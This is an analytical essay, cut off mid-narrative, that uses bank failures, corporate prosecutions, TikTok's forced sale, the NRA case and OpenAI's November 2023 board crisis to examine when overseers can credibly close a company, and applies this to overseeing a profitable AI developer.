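Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of investments. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. S&P Global reported that the FDIC heard about the run that evening and that regulators worked through the night on a response. On 10 March California's financial regulator took possession of the bank under section 592 of the state's Financial Code. California DFPI's two-page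 *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) describes the bank as sound before the run and insolvent after it.

Again, regulators had seen problems much earlier. The state's commissioner, Hewlett (2023), told the Senate that supervisors had raised concerns about the bank's access to cash in 2021 and about its exposure to interest rates in 2022. They gave the bank time to fix these problems. After the run, the bank could no longer pay its customers, so regulators could no longer choose to let it stay open.

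No buyer was ready, so the FDIC created a temporary "bridge bank" and moved all the deposits into it by Monday morning. The FDIC (2023) announced that it had removed the senior managers and would not protect shareholders or certain creditors. Two weeks later, First Citizens Bank agreed to take all the deposits and loans. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDIC kept about $90 billion in remaining assets to sell.

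Federal insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. The government used an emergency exception to protect these customers in full rather than let them bear part of the loss, because it feared that runs would spread to other banks. *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection* (Felton, 2025) gives $16.7 billion as the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed two days later. Other banks are paying that cost through a charge that the FDIC estimated in 2024 would fall on 115 banking groups, each with at least $5 billion in assets.

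The government closed the insolvent bank, as everyone expected, but abandoned its policy of making uninsured depositors take losses. That policy was time-inconsistent, like refusing to protect houses on a flood plain, because enforcing it looked too dangerous once the run had started. Protecting the depositors made the closure easier to carry out by moving much of its cost to other banks, which had no part in the decision. It also gave large depositors less reason to be careful next time.

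### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was legally based in Luxembourg but did much of its business from London, and it had branches in about 70 countries. On 5 July 1991, regulators in several countries shut it down. The closure affected a million people around the world, according to Foot's *Dirty Money*, and the bank owed its creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*.

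Regulators had no buyer for the whole of BCCI, and fraud had made its accounts useless for working out what it owned. Herring uses the case in *BCCI & Barings* to show how fraud and an international structure can defeat bankruptcy procedures. Regulators had to act together, because closing the bank only in London could have left managers elsewhere free to move money. Many customers lost access to their savings, and Britain's deposit protection scheme covered only 75% of the first £20,000. In *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (Major, 1993), the prime minister said he expected most depositors to get back about three quarters of their money through the scheme.

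Regulators could have acted earlier. In January 1990, eighteen months before the closure, BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. The Bank of England, which supervised its British business, supported attempts to reorganise BCCI under its main shareholders in Abu Dhabi. In June 1991 accountants gave the Bank of England a report describing fraud on a vast scale, and regulators closed BCCI within weeks.

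A House of Commons committee criticised how long the Bank of England had taken to act, as the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *House of Commons Report on BCCI Urges Regulatory Reforms* (1992) notes. The government commissioned an inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham, a senior judge, who reported in October 1992. According to Fraud Intelligence's *Lords back Bank*, Bingham supported the view that the Bank acted too late. Major disagreed with blaming regulators and attributed the collapse to a "gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud". Both views can be true, since a fraud that regulators did not cause could still have grown while they waited.

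The officials who waited to close BCCI faced few consequences. The Independent reported that the government and the Bank insisted nobody would lose their job over Bingham's criticisms. British law also protected the Bank from most lawsuits. BCCI's liquidators sued it anyway, alleging deliberate misconduct, and dropped the case in 2005. Because legal immunity makes it hard for a company's owners or its victims to sue, it can make an overseer more willing to close the company, but also more willing to relent.

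### Arthur Andersen and ITT: closure without an order to close

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with about 85,000 staff, including 28,000 in the United States. It audited the energy company Enron and destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, recounts how the firm and the Justice Department negotiated over a guilty plea. When the talks failed, prosecutors charged the firm with a single count of obstructing justice. They announced the charge in March 2002, and a jury convicted the firm in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies in the United States.

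The Justice Department's prosecution put Andersen out of business, even though the department had no power to dissolve the firm. Clients began leaving before the trial, because an audit is worth little if investors distrust the auditor. The conviction also disqualified the firm from auditing companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its partners lost much of their wealth, while many staff and clients moved to the remaining large accounting firms. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, when Andersen was no longer a working firm. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the prosecution, explains that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict with almost no proof of guilty intent.

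The case made prosecutors more reluctant to charge large companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defence lawyers repeated the story for years as a warning that one indictment could put thousands of innocent people out of work. Prosecutors increasingly used deferred prosecution agreements, in which they postpone prosecution and drop the charges if the company pays a penalty and reforms.

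In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of a conviction. Markoff concludes that prosecutors should charge more companies and reserve deferred prosecution for extraordinary circumstances.

The finding is good evidence that a conviction does not usually destroy a company, but weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict. If prosecutors offered deferred prosecution to the most fragile firms, the convicted firms would mostly be ones that could survive. A study of convictions would also miss any company that collapsed after being charged but before a verdict. And Andersen was a partnership whose business depended on being trusted, so neither it nor a manufacturer is a good guide to how the other would fare.

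Markoff's result makes bringing a case less risky for a prosecutor, so a threat to prosecute should be easier to believe. But it also means that the threat is usually one of fines and embarrassment. A conviction closes a company only if the company depends on something that the conviction takes away.

ITT Technical Institute, a for-profit college chain with more than 100 US campuses, depended on federal student aid. On 25 August 2016, the Department of Education barred it from enrolling new students who used that aid and told it to raise its financial guarantee to about $247 million. Existing students could still receive aid, and nobody had ordered the colleges to close, but ITT closed all of them twelve days later. Most of its more than 8,000 employees lost their jobs, and tens of thousands of students had to transfer or abandon their courses.

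The department had also been slow to act. In 2022 it cancelled $3.9 billion in loans owed by about 208,000 former students because ITT had misled students for years. Much of that cost arose before the closure, and earlier action might have reduced it.

In both cases an overseer took a limited step, and the firm's own weaknesses then led it to close. This can be easier than ordering a firm to close, because the overseer can hope that the firm will survive and can say that it did not choose the outcome. But it also gives the overseer less control. If prosecutors had changed their minds in April, they could not have brought Andersen's clients back.

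### Boards that close their own companies

Everyone who acted in these cases came from outside the company. There appears to be no well-known example of a board shutting down a large, healthy company for the sake of its mission. Boards that vote to liquidate usually do so because the business is in trouble. Silvergate Bank, for example, announced its own liquidation two days before California closed Silicon Valley Bank (FDIC, 2023). Silvergate had already lost most of its cryptocurrency customers' deposits.

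Ladar Levison, the founder of Lavabit, shut down the encrypted email service in August 2013 after the US government demanded encryption keys that would have exposed the messages of all its roughly 400,000 users. The service was working and had customers, but staying open would have meant breaking its founding promise of privacy. Levison could make the decision alone because he owned the business. Some charitable foundations also close deliberately after giving away all their money, though they have no shareholders who would lose by it.

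There is no obvious precedent for a board closing a company when the company's mission called for it. That doesn't prove a board never would, because few large companies have had both a mission that could call for closure and a board with the power to order it.

### What made closure possible

The closures differ in several ways that affect how much an overseer had to give up.

| Case | Was the firm already failing? | Who could take its customers? | Was there a standard procedure? |
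|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2008–2013 | Yes | A buyer in 463 of 489 cases | Yes |
| Washington Mutual | Yes, because of a run | JPMorgan Chase | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes, because of a run | A bridge bank, then First Citizens | Yes, with an emergency exception |
| BCCI | Yes, though fraud hid it | Nobody for the whole bank | Only within individual countries |
| Arthur Andersen | No | Other large accounting firms | None for closing it |
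| ITT | No, but in serious regulatory trouble | Other colleges, for some students | For restricting aid, not for closing it |

The overseers in these cases ordered only failing firms to close, so they were mostly deciding when the losses would be revealed and who would bear them. BCCI shows that overseers can close a failing firm without a buyer or a unified procedure, but its regulators waited until the evidence was overwhelming, and customers suffered more because of the delay.

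A regulator's financial independence from a firm seems to affect when it closes the firm more than whether it does. The Office of Thrift Supervision closed a bank that supplied a large share of its income, but only after a run had made that income doubtful. The FDIC also gets its money from banks, but no single bank matters much to its budget, and it can collect more from the others after a closure.

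### Which conditions hold for a profitable AI company

An overseer that closed a profitable AI company would destroy a business worth a great deal to its shareholders, staff and customers. It could not point to a balance sheet, as a regulator can with a failing bank, to show that most of the value had already gone. A company that loses money may eventually run out of it, and closing it then would destroy less value. But its models could become dangerous well before then. A company could be at its most valuable just after training a far more capable model, which is also when its overseers might be most worried.

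An AI company's overseer would also have no bank run to force a decision. Regulators waited for years with Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank, then acted within days because the banks could not meet withdrawals. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous might arrive gradually and remain open to argument. The company could keep operating throughout, so the overseer could keep delaying a decision to wait for more tests.

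Finding a substitute looks more promising. Several companies sell AI models that can do much the same work, so many customers could switch, although rivals might lack the computing power to serve all of them at once. Switching would reduce the harm from a closure, but it would not help much if the rivals were taking the same risks.

Copying the bank procedure more closely would create a different problem. The FDIC keeps a failed bank's useful operations running under a new owner, which is a large part of why closure is tolerable. An overseer who wanted to stop a dangerous AI model would have to exclude the model from the sale and accept a larger loss.

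There is hardly any standard procedure for closing a leading AI developer, and nobody has done it. An attorney general who tried would have no list of approved buyers, no experienced receivership staff and no fund to pay for the transition. Even the FDIC, which had rehearsed large failures, had not planned for a crisis as fast as the one in 2008.

Some overseers depend on the company for money more than others. A state attorney general's office is not funded by an AI company's fees, but a foundation whose wealth is mainly shares in the company it oversees would lose far more by closing it than the Office of Thrift Supervision stood to lose by closing Washington Mutual.

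Judging by these cases, a profitable AI company is more likely to end as Andersen and ITT did, after an overseer takes away something it can't do without, such as its customers' trust, its access to computing power or its right to sell in a large market. The overseer would not have to order the company to close, but it might also be unable to prevent the closure.

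## Companies that were spared although the power existed

Forbearance is an overseer's decision not to use a power even though the conditions for using it are met. Regulators often practise it in small ways, such as giving a bank another quarter to repair its accounts. Forbearance towards a whole company is harder to hide, and the records of several cases since 2012 show clearly what the overseers feared and what they accepted instead.

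Overseers may spare a company because they think closing it would hurt too many people outside it, because politicians want it kept open, or because they accept a bargain that achieves most of what they wanted. Sometimes an overseer does seek closure, but the company survives because a court refuses to order it.

A company's survival doesn't prove that the threat against it was empty. In the shutdown game, a threat that works never has to be carried out, and when a company concedes at the last minute, outsiders may think the overseer backed down. So it matters what the company gave up, whether it would have done so without the threat, and whether the concession dealt with the original problem.

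### Too big to fail

The phrase "too big to fail" became popular after the rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets. In May 1984 large depositors, many of them foreign, began withdrawing their money. Nearly 2,300 other banks had funds in Continental, and 66 of them had more there than their entire capital. The FDIC promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, including those owed far more than the insurance limit, and later took about 80% of the shares. The old shareholders lost almost everything and the senior managers lost their jobs, but the bank stayed open.

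That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises nationally chartered banks, indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that when the news came out, shares in the banks thought to be among the eleven rose by about 1.3% on average, while shares in banks left out fell. Investors evidently thought the promise of forbearance made the protected banks more valuable.

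Size raises K, what the overseer loses by carrying out a shutdown, because more people are hurt when a large company closes. But a large company can also do more harm if it stays open, so the overseer also loses more by relenting. The company is too big to fail only if K has grown faster than the loss from relenting.

### HSBC

HSBC, a London-based bank, allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. It also processed about $660 million in payments that US sanctions prohibited, in some cases after removing the names of the countries involved. The Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended that the bank plead guilty. The department instead settled in December 2012 for a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. HSBC admitted the facts and paid about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks' income by one analyst's estimate. Prosecutors charged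 none of its staff.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. On a call on 4 September 2012, a Justice Department official told other agencies for the first time that the department might seek a guilty plea from HSBC. Britain's financial regulator was on the call, and a Treasury official called the news a bombshell. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied in the Treasury secretary. Osborne warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

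The agencies spoke again the next day. The Comptroller's office said that a conviction would require it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, and that it could not rule one out. The British regulator replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. The Justice Department said that it was still strongly considering prosecution but wanted to understand the consequences first. The department then stopped joining the weekly calls. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder met the bank's executives and offered them the deferred prosecution agreement.

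The emails are good evidence of the warnings prosecutors received, but they record what Treasury officials heard, and the Justice Department gave the investigators none of its own papers. The committee never formally adopted its staff's report, which accuses a Democratic administration of misleading Congress. Still, Holder told senators in March 2013 that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. Two months later he told the House that banks were "not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case it could prove.

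Nobody seems to have had a reliable estimate of K. The Justice Department asked the Treasury what a prosecution would do to the financial system, and the Treasury said it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most alarming forecasts came from British officials, who may have been right but also had reasons to protect a British bank. An overseer that can't make its own estimate of the damage has to rely on estimates from people who would prefer it not to act.

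Much of the feared damage also depended on a second overseer, because a guilty plea would not have closed HSBC's American business unless the Comptroller then revoked its charter. In 2014 two other very large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States after prosecutors had worked with regulators to make sure that the banks could keep their licences. Both stayed in business. The pleas suggest that prosecutors could have convicted HSBC safely, but only if regulators had first agreed not to close it.

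Under its agreement with prosecutors, HSBC accepted an outside monitor and spent heavily on controls, and prosecutors kept the right to revive the charges until the agreement expired in December 2017. These terms may have served to stop the laundering nearly as well as a conviction, but the agreement was a poor demonstration of firmness. Holder offered it on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis with a deadline of 14 November, yet Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that HSBC was still editing the documents in December. The first draft took away a whole year's bonus from executives whose compliance score was too low. The final version applied only to senior executives and made losing the bonus possible rather than automatic.

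### Credit Suisse

After 2008, governments tried to make it less costly to close a giant bank. Under the rules they agreed, such a bank must issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if it fails. Shareholders lose their investment, bondholders become the new owners, and the bank reopens the following Monday with fresh capital. This form of resolution is much milder than liquidation because the bank's essential work continues. Credit Suisse was the first of the world's most important banks to come close to this kind of resolution.

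Customers had been leaving Credit Suisse since October 2022. Withdrawals accelerated when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and by Sunday 19 March the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) considered the bank unable to survive. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that FINMA was ready to carry out a resolution that day. FINMA had valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and shown it to American and British regulators, who said they would support it. The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse.

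| | Resolution as prepared | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about CHF 16 billion) | Lose everything | Lost everything |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds (over CHF 50 billion) | Become the bank's new owners | Kept their bonds |
| Central bank lending made available under emergency law | CHF 100 billion | Up to CHF 200 billion |
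| State guarantee against losses | None planned | CHF 9 billion, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion |

The authorities feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread panic. They also doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse as an independent bank. Many of the bonds belonged to American investors, and staff at the US securities regulator thought it would be hard to produce the legally required financial disclosures over a weekend.

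It is hard to know whether the fear of panic was justified. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, who had generally expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. It also cites a Swiss expert group, the Expertengruppe Bankenstabilität (2023). Most of the people that group interviewed rated the danger of a global crisis much lower than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. But the officials, unlike the people interviewed, would have had to answer for a crisis.

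FINMA maintains that it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the takeover talks had failed. But after 79 hearings, the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that it remained unclear which solution the authorities would have adopted, since they were also considering temporary public ownership and a forced merger. This matters because a prepared plan is a credible threat only if the overseer would use it when no better choice turned up. The Swiss authorities had several other choices, partly because the government could create new ones by emergency decree. It used such a decree to stop both banks' shareholders from voting on the takeover.

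The deal's immediate results were good. Markets calmed, Credit Suisse repaid its state-backed emergency loans, and UBS gave up the state guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. The Swiss government reads the parliamentary inquiry as confirming that the takeover was preferable to the alternatives. Credit Suisse also ceased to exist as an independent company, so its managers hardly escaped the consequences. Its shareholders, however, received CHF 3 billion that they would not have received under the resolution.

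The damage to the credibility of later threats may be larger. Aymo Brunetti, an economist whose work shaped the Swiss rules, argued that the authorities had broken the promise behind them and severely weakened their own credibility, according to The Swiss Times' *CS crisis puts "too-big-to-fail" regulation to the test*. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, pointed out that the resolution would have needed less public support, according to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*. Switzerland also now has one giant bank instead of two. If UBS fails, no domestic rival of similar size will be able to take it over, and the authorities will face a higher K than in 2023.

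FINMA had also been lenient for years before that weekend. According to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee, it made preliminary inquiries into 42 suspected violations at Credit Suisse between 2012 and 2022 and opened formal proceedings in 11 of them. It repeated some demands year after year, mostly in letters instead of binding orders. It could have found that the bank's leaders no longer met the licensing requirement of proper conduct, and the committee regretted that FINMA never did.

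In 2017 FINMA also granted Credit Suisse's main operating company an accounting concession that let it report more capital. FINMA expected the concession to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it was worth CHF 15.3 billion when it first took effect at the end of 2019. Without it, the company's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in 2019 to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. Investors and journalists could not easily see this, and FINMA did not have to demand new capital while it might still have been fairly easy to raise.

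Politics contributed. The inquiry found that from about 2015 the government was reluctant to make Swiss rules stricter than those of competing financial centres, although FINMA and the central bank wanted stronger ones. FINMA's chairman resigned midway through a second term after relations with the finance minister deteriorated. The inquiry blamed the bank's own leaders for the crisis and did not find that official misconduct caused it. But each earlier concession left the authorities with fewer good choices in March 2023.

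### TikTok and the politics of delay

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. The law directed enforcement at other companies, and app stores and hosting firms risked fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept serving TikTok after the deadline. The app had about 170 million users in the United States.

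ByteDance challenged the law, but two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the law did not violate the right to free speech. TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the ban. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February, when the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not be punished.

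The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced. The president granted five, whose dates come from the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) and from later reporting:

| Order signed | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
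| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45% of the new joint venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under the 20% at which the law would have treated the venture as foreign-controlled. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts estimated it earned from advertising in a year.

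TikTok is the best evidence among these cases that a threat can work without being carried out. The US government had been demanding a sale since 2020, and ByteDance gave up majority ownership only after the courts had upheld a law that could close the business. The low price also suggests that ByteDance sold under pressure, although it kept the algorithm that chooses which videos people see and licenses it to the joint venture.

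That licence makes it doubtful that the sale solved the original problem. Under the law, a sale counted only if it ended any cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm. The joint venture says that it will retrain the algorithm on American data and that Oracle will check its security. In *tiktok ban*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and colleagues point out that users never had to change apps and conclude that the alarm was unjustified. But the same facts could also mean that the danger was real and the government settled for too little. Either way, the president could postpone the penalty and decide whether the sale met the law's conditions. An official with both powers can always avoid a shutdown by declaring that the company has complied.

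A popular app is an obvious case for political delay because millions of voters would notice its absence. In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) looked for the same effect in less conspicuous decisions. They studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed during the seven-year sample, meaning, for example, that the government took them over or withdrew their licences. Brown and Dinç used a statistical model of how long each bank survived to compare the chance of government action at different points in the electoral cycle.

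Governments were much less likely to act against a failing bank before an election than after one. The difference remained when Brown and Dinç controlled for the bank's finances, the state of the economy, loans from the International Monetary Fund and lasting differences between countries. It also remained when they controlled for early elections and changes of ruling party, which might otherwise have explained why closures came after elections.

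The pattern is hard to explain by concern for the public, because closing a bank is no less harmful the day after an election than the day before. It fits an overseer whose interests differ from the public's. But the closures in the study were delayed, and most presumably happened in the end. A bank's losses may grow during the delay, which is expensive but usually bearable. With a dangerous AI system, a year's delay might be too long, so a government that hesitated only before elections could still be an unreliable overseer.

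### When a court refuses

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun-rights group, is a nonprofit that New York chartered in 1871. In August 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve it, alleging that its leaders had spent tens of millions of dollars on themselves and their associates. James was clearly willing to dissolve the NRA, but a judge prevented it.

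In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen struck out the claim to dissolve the NRA and allowed most of the others to continue. In his view, dissolution required a kind of public harm that the complaint did not describe. He accepted that the allegations were serious if true, but they mainly described harm to the NRA and its members and donors, which the court could remedy by removing officials and making them repay money. Closing the organisation would also have affected the speech and assembly of millions of members who had done nothing wrong.

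The rest of the lawsuit achieved a good deal. Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for three decades, resigned days before the trial in January 2024. A jury found him liable for misusing the organisation's money and ordered him to repay more than $4 million. Cohen later barred him from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. These remedies may have been enough if the aim was to stop the misuse of donations. But they came after the threat of dissolution had gone, so that threat can't have done much to bring them about.

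While the threat of dissolution lasted, the NRA tried to escape it. In January 2021 it filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would move its legal home there, beyond the reach of New York's regulators. A federal judge dismissed the filing that May, finding that the NRA had made it to gain an unfair advantage over the attorney general. The NRA's leaders must have thought dissolution was likely enough to justify the attempt. A believable threat can lead a company to try to evade its overseer as well as obey it.

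An attorney general who wanted to dissolve an AI company for endangering the public would have a better argument on public harm than James had. But the judge's other point would still apply, and a court would ask why an order to stop one project or replace the directors would not be enough. An overseer may therefore have to try the milder remedies first and show that they failed, which takes time and gives the company warning.

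### Too many to fail

A company can also be hard to close because others are in the same trouble. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, modelled how a regulator deals with failed banks. Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank and know how to run it, but when many fail together, the few survivors can't afford them all. The remaining buyers are outsiders who would make worse use of the loans, so the regulator does better by rescuing some of the banks.

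Banks that expect to be rescued if they fail together have a reason to take the same risks. In an invented example, two banks each lend to an industry with a 10% chance of collapse. If they lend to different industries that collapse independently, then when one bank fails, there is only a 10% chance that the other has failed too. If they lend to the same industry and one fails, both do, and the regulator rescues them. A bank might therefore prefer the industry its rival lends to, even if it offered slightly lower profits. Banks also have a reason to take different risks, because a bank that survives alone can buy its failed rival cheaply.

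Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger reason than large ones to take the same risks as other banks. A regulator might rescue a large bank that failed alone, but a small bank can expect help only if others fail with it. The regulator would like to announce that it will close failed banks however many there are, but that policy is time-inconsistent because once many banks have failed, rescuing some of them becomes the better choice.

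In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinç tested whether governments behave as the model predicts. They returned to 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and used a statistical model that treats the different ways a bank can end as competing risks. Governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. The effect was stronger for larger banks and where the government was running a large budget deficit. It remained when they controlled for financial crises or bank size.

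The link with deficits suggests that governments sometimes leave a bank open because they can't pay to close it, as the American thrift insurer did in the 1980s. The results may not apply as well to rich countries, which can borrow more easily and many of which now have standing procedures for failed banks. Weak banks may also resemble each other in ways that balance sheets do not show.

The leading AI developers resemble one another, as the crowded banks did. They use similar methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and watch each other's releases closely. If testers found a dangerous tendency in one company's models, regulators would have reason to look for it in the others. A regulator that found it everywhere would have to close the whole industry, tolerate the danger or pick one company to punish for something they all did. A developer can benefit from this without planning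 to, just by doing what its rivals do.

### How expecting to be spared changes a company

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned factories in socialist economies rarely closed, because the state covered their losses, however large. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected to be rescued had little reason to control costs or refuse a doubtful investment.

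Kornai's factories belonged to a state that might have had political reasons to keep them open. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can also keep funding projects that lose money. Suppose a project costs 10 to start. If it turns out to be slow, it needs another 10 and then returns 15. The lender would never knowingly start a slow project, because it loses 5 overall. But once the first 10 is gone, spending another 10 to receive 15 is a good decision. The person proposing the project knows from the start whether it is slow, and that the lender will pay twice. So people propose slow projects, and the lender finances them because it can't tell which ones are slow.

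The lender could avoid this if it were unable to pay a second time. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a small lender runs out of money and has to bring in another one. The first lender then keeps only part of the final return, so it puts less effort into supervising the project, which makes the project worth less. If the project would now return only 9, nobody will spend another 10 on it. People with slow projects foresee this and don't apply. But small lenders will also refuse some slow projects that would have been profitable overall.

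The threat to stop paying is believable here because the lender has no attractive alternative, not because it is resolute. The Swiss government was in the opposite position in March 2023. It could lend, issue guarantees and change the law within days, so it could nearly always find a better option than its announced plan. An overseer with fewer resources and less freedom might have made a more credible threat, although the Swiss public might have been worse off that weekend.

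For a company under threat of closure, the equivalent of a slow project is a risky commitment that the company would avoid if it expected the overseer to act. It might train a model before it knows how to control it, or let hospitals and government departments come to depend on a product that it may have to withdraw. Each commitment, like a house on the flood plain, makes it harder for the overseer to carry out its threat. AI companies' financial ties to their investors and suppliers can have the same effect.

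None of the four cases proves that an organisation took more risk because it expected forbearance. Credit Suisse comes closest. Between 2010 and 2022 it lost a total of CHF 33.7 billion and paid CHF 39.8 billion in bonuses and other variable pay, and the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee describes it as ignoring FINMA's demands for years. But its managers may have believed that the next strategy would work. Poor judgement can produce the same record as an expectation of rescue, and the bank did lose its independence in the end.

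### Cases that do not become famous

Overseers shut down organizations more often than one would guess from the cases of HSBC, Credit Suisse, TikTok and the NRA. Those four are well known partly because they were so large or so controversial, which also made them hard to close. Regulators have closed thousands of banks as a matter of routine. Brown and Dinç's sample included large banks whether or not they made headlines, and a quarter of them failed in seven years. New York's attorney general also has more success with smaller targets. In 2018 the Donald J. Trump Foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision while the state was suing it.

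The record also omits some cases of leniency. Congress obtained the emails about HSBC only after three years of requests and a subpoena. The Swiss inquiry had to examine more than 30,000 pages to explain FINMA's dealings with Credit Suisse, and it still could not fully establish the reasons for the 2017 concession. Leniency towards a company that later recovers usually prompts no inquiry. Threats that succeeded early are just as hard to count, because nobody has a reason to write about a company that quietly drops a dangerous plan.

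The famous cases are therefore a poor guide for most companies, but they are more relevant to a leading AI developer, which is likely to be large, politically prominent and closely connected to other firms. Its overseers would probably hear warnings much like those the Justice Department heard about HSBC, and they would have even less experience in judging whether the warnings were true.

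## When staff and partners can leave: OpenAI in November 2023

The overseers who spared HSBC and Credit Suisse worried about the damage a closure would do. An overseer may also hold back because closing the company would not end the work. If the staff can carry on elsewhere with the same technology and enough computers, a shutdown would still do all that damage but achieve little.

In the shutdown game, the overseer loses 30 by relenting and K by closing the company. If staff and partners can leave and continue the work elsewhere, a share s of the danger survives the closure, and the overseer will act only if K is below 30(1 − s). When 90% of the danger survives, K must be below 3. If the work would move to a less careful firm, s is greater than 1, and closing the company makes matters worse even if K is zero.

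OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

### What the board controlled

In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The agreement also obliged the business to put the charitable mission above everything else, according to Not For Private Gain. Investors had no board seats and no vote on who held them. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*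 (Confino, 2023) quotes a governance specialist who found it unusual for people supplying so much capital to have so little say.

Microsoft had more say than this suggests. Its $1 billion investment in 2019 made up 85% of what the outside partners had contributed, and major decisions needed the approval of partners who had contributed more than half. An internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in court filings lists mergers and dissolution among those decisions. Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and now head of Anthropic, had wanted OpenAI to stay free to merge with a rival and assist it. He discovered Microsoft's veto over mergers as the deal was closing and felt it betrayed most of OpenAI's charter, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026).

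By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology. The board could dismiss a chief executive on its own, but it apparently could not dissolve the business unless Microsoft agreed.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six board seats that autumn. The other four members were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

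At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. The head of research and several colleagues resigned too. The directors had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they wanted her as interim chief executive only on Thursday night. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire.

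Altman flew home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". One of his allies was Josh Kushner, whose investment firm, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner said later, according to an excerpt from the New Yorker investigation on Readwise. Thrive paused its investment and signalled it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the same investigation.

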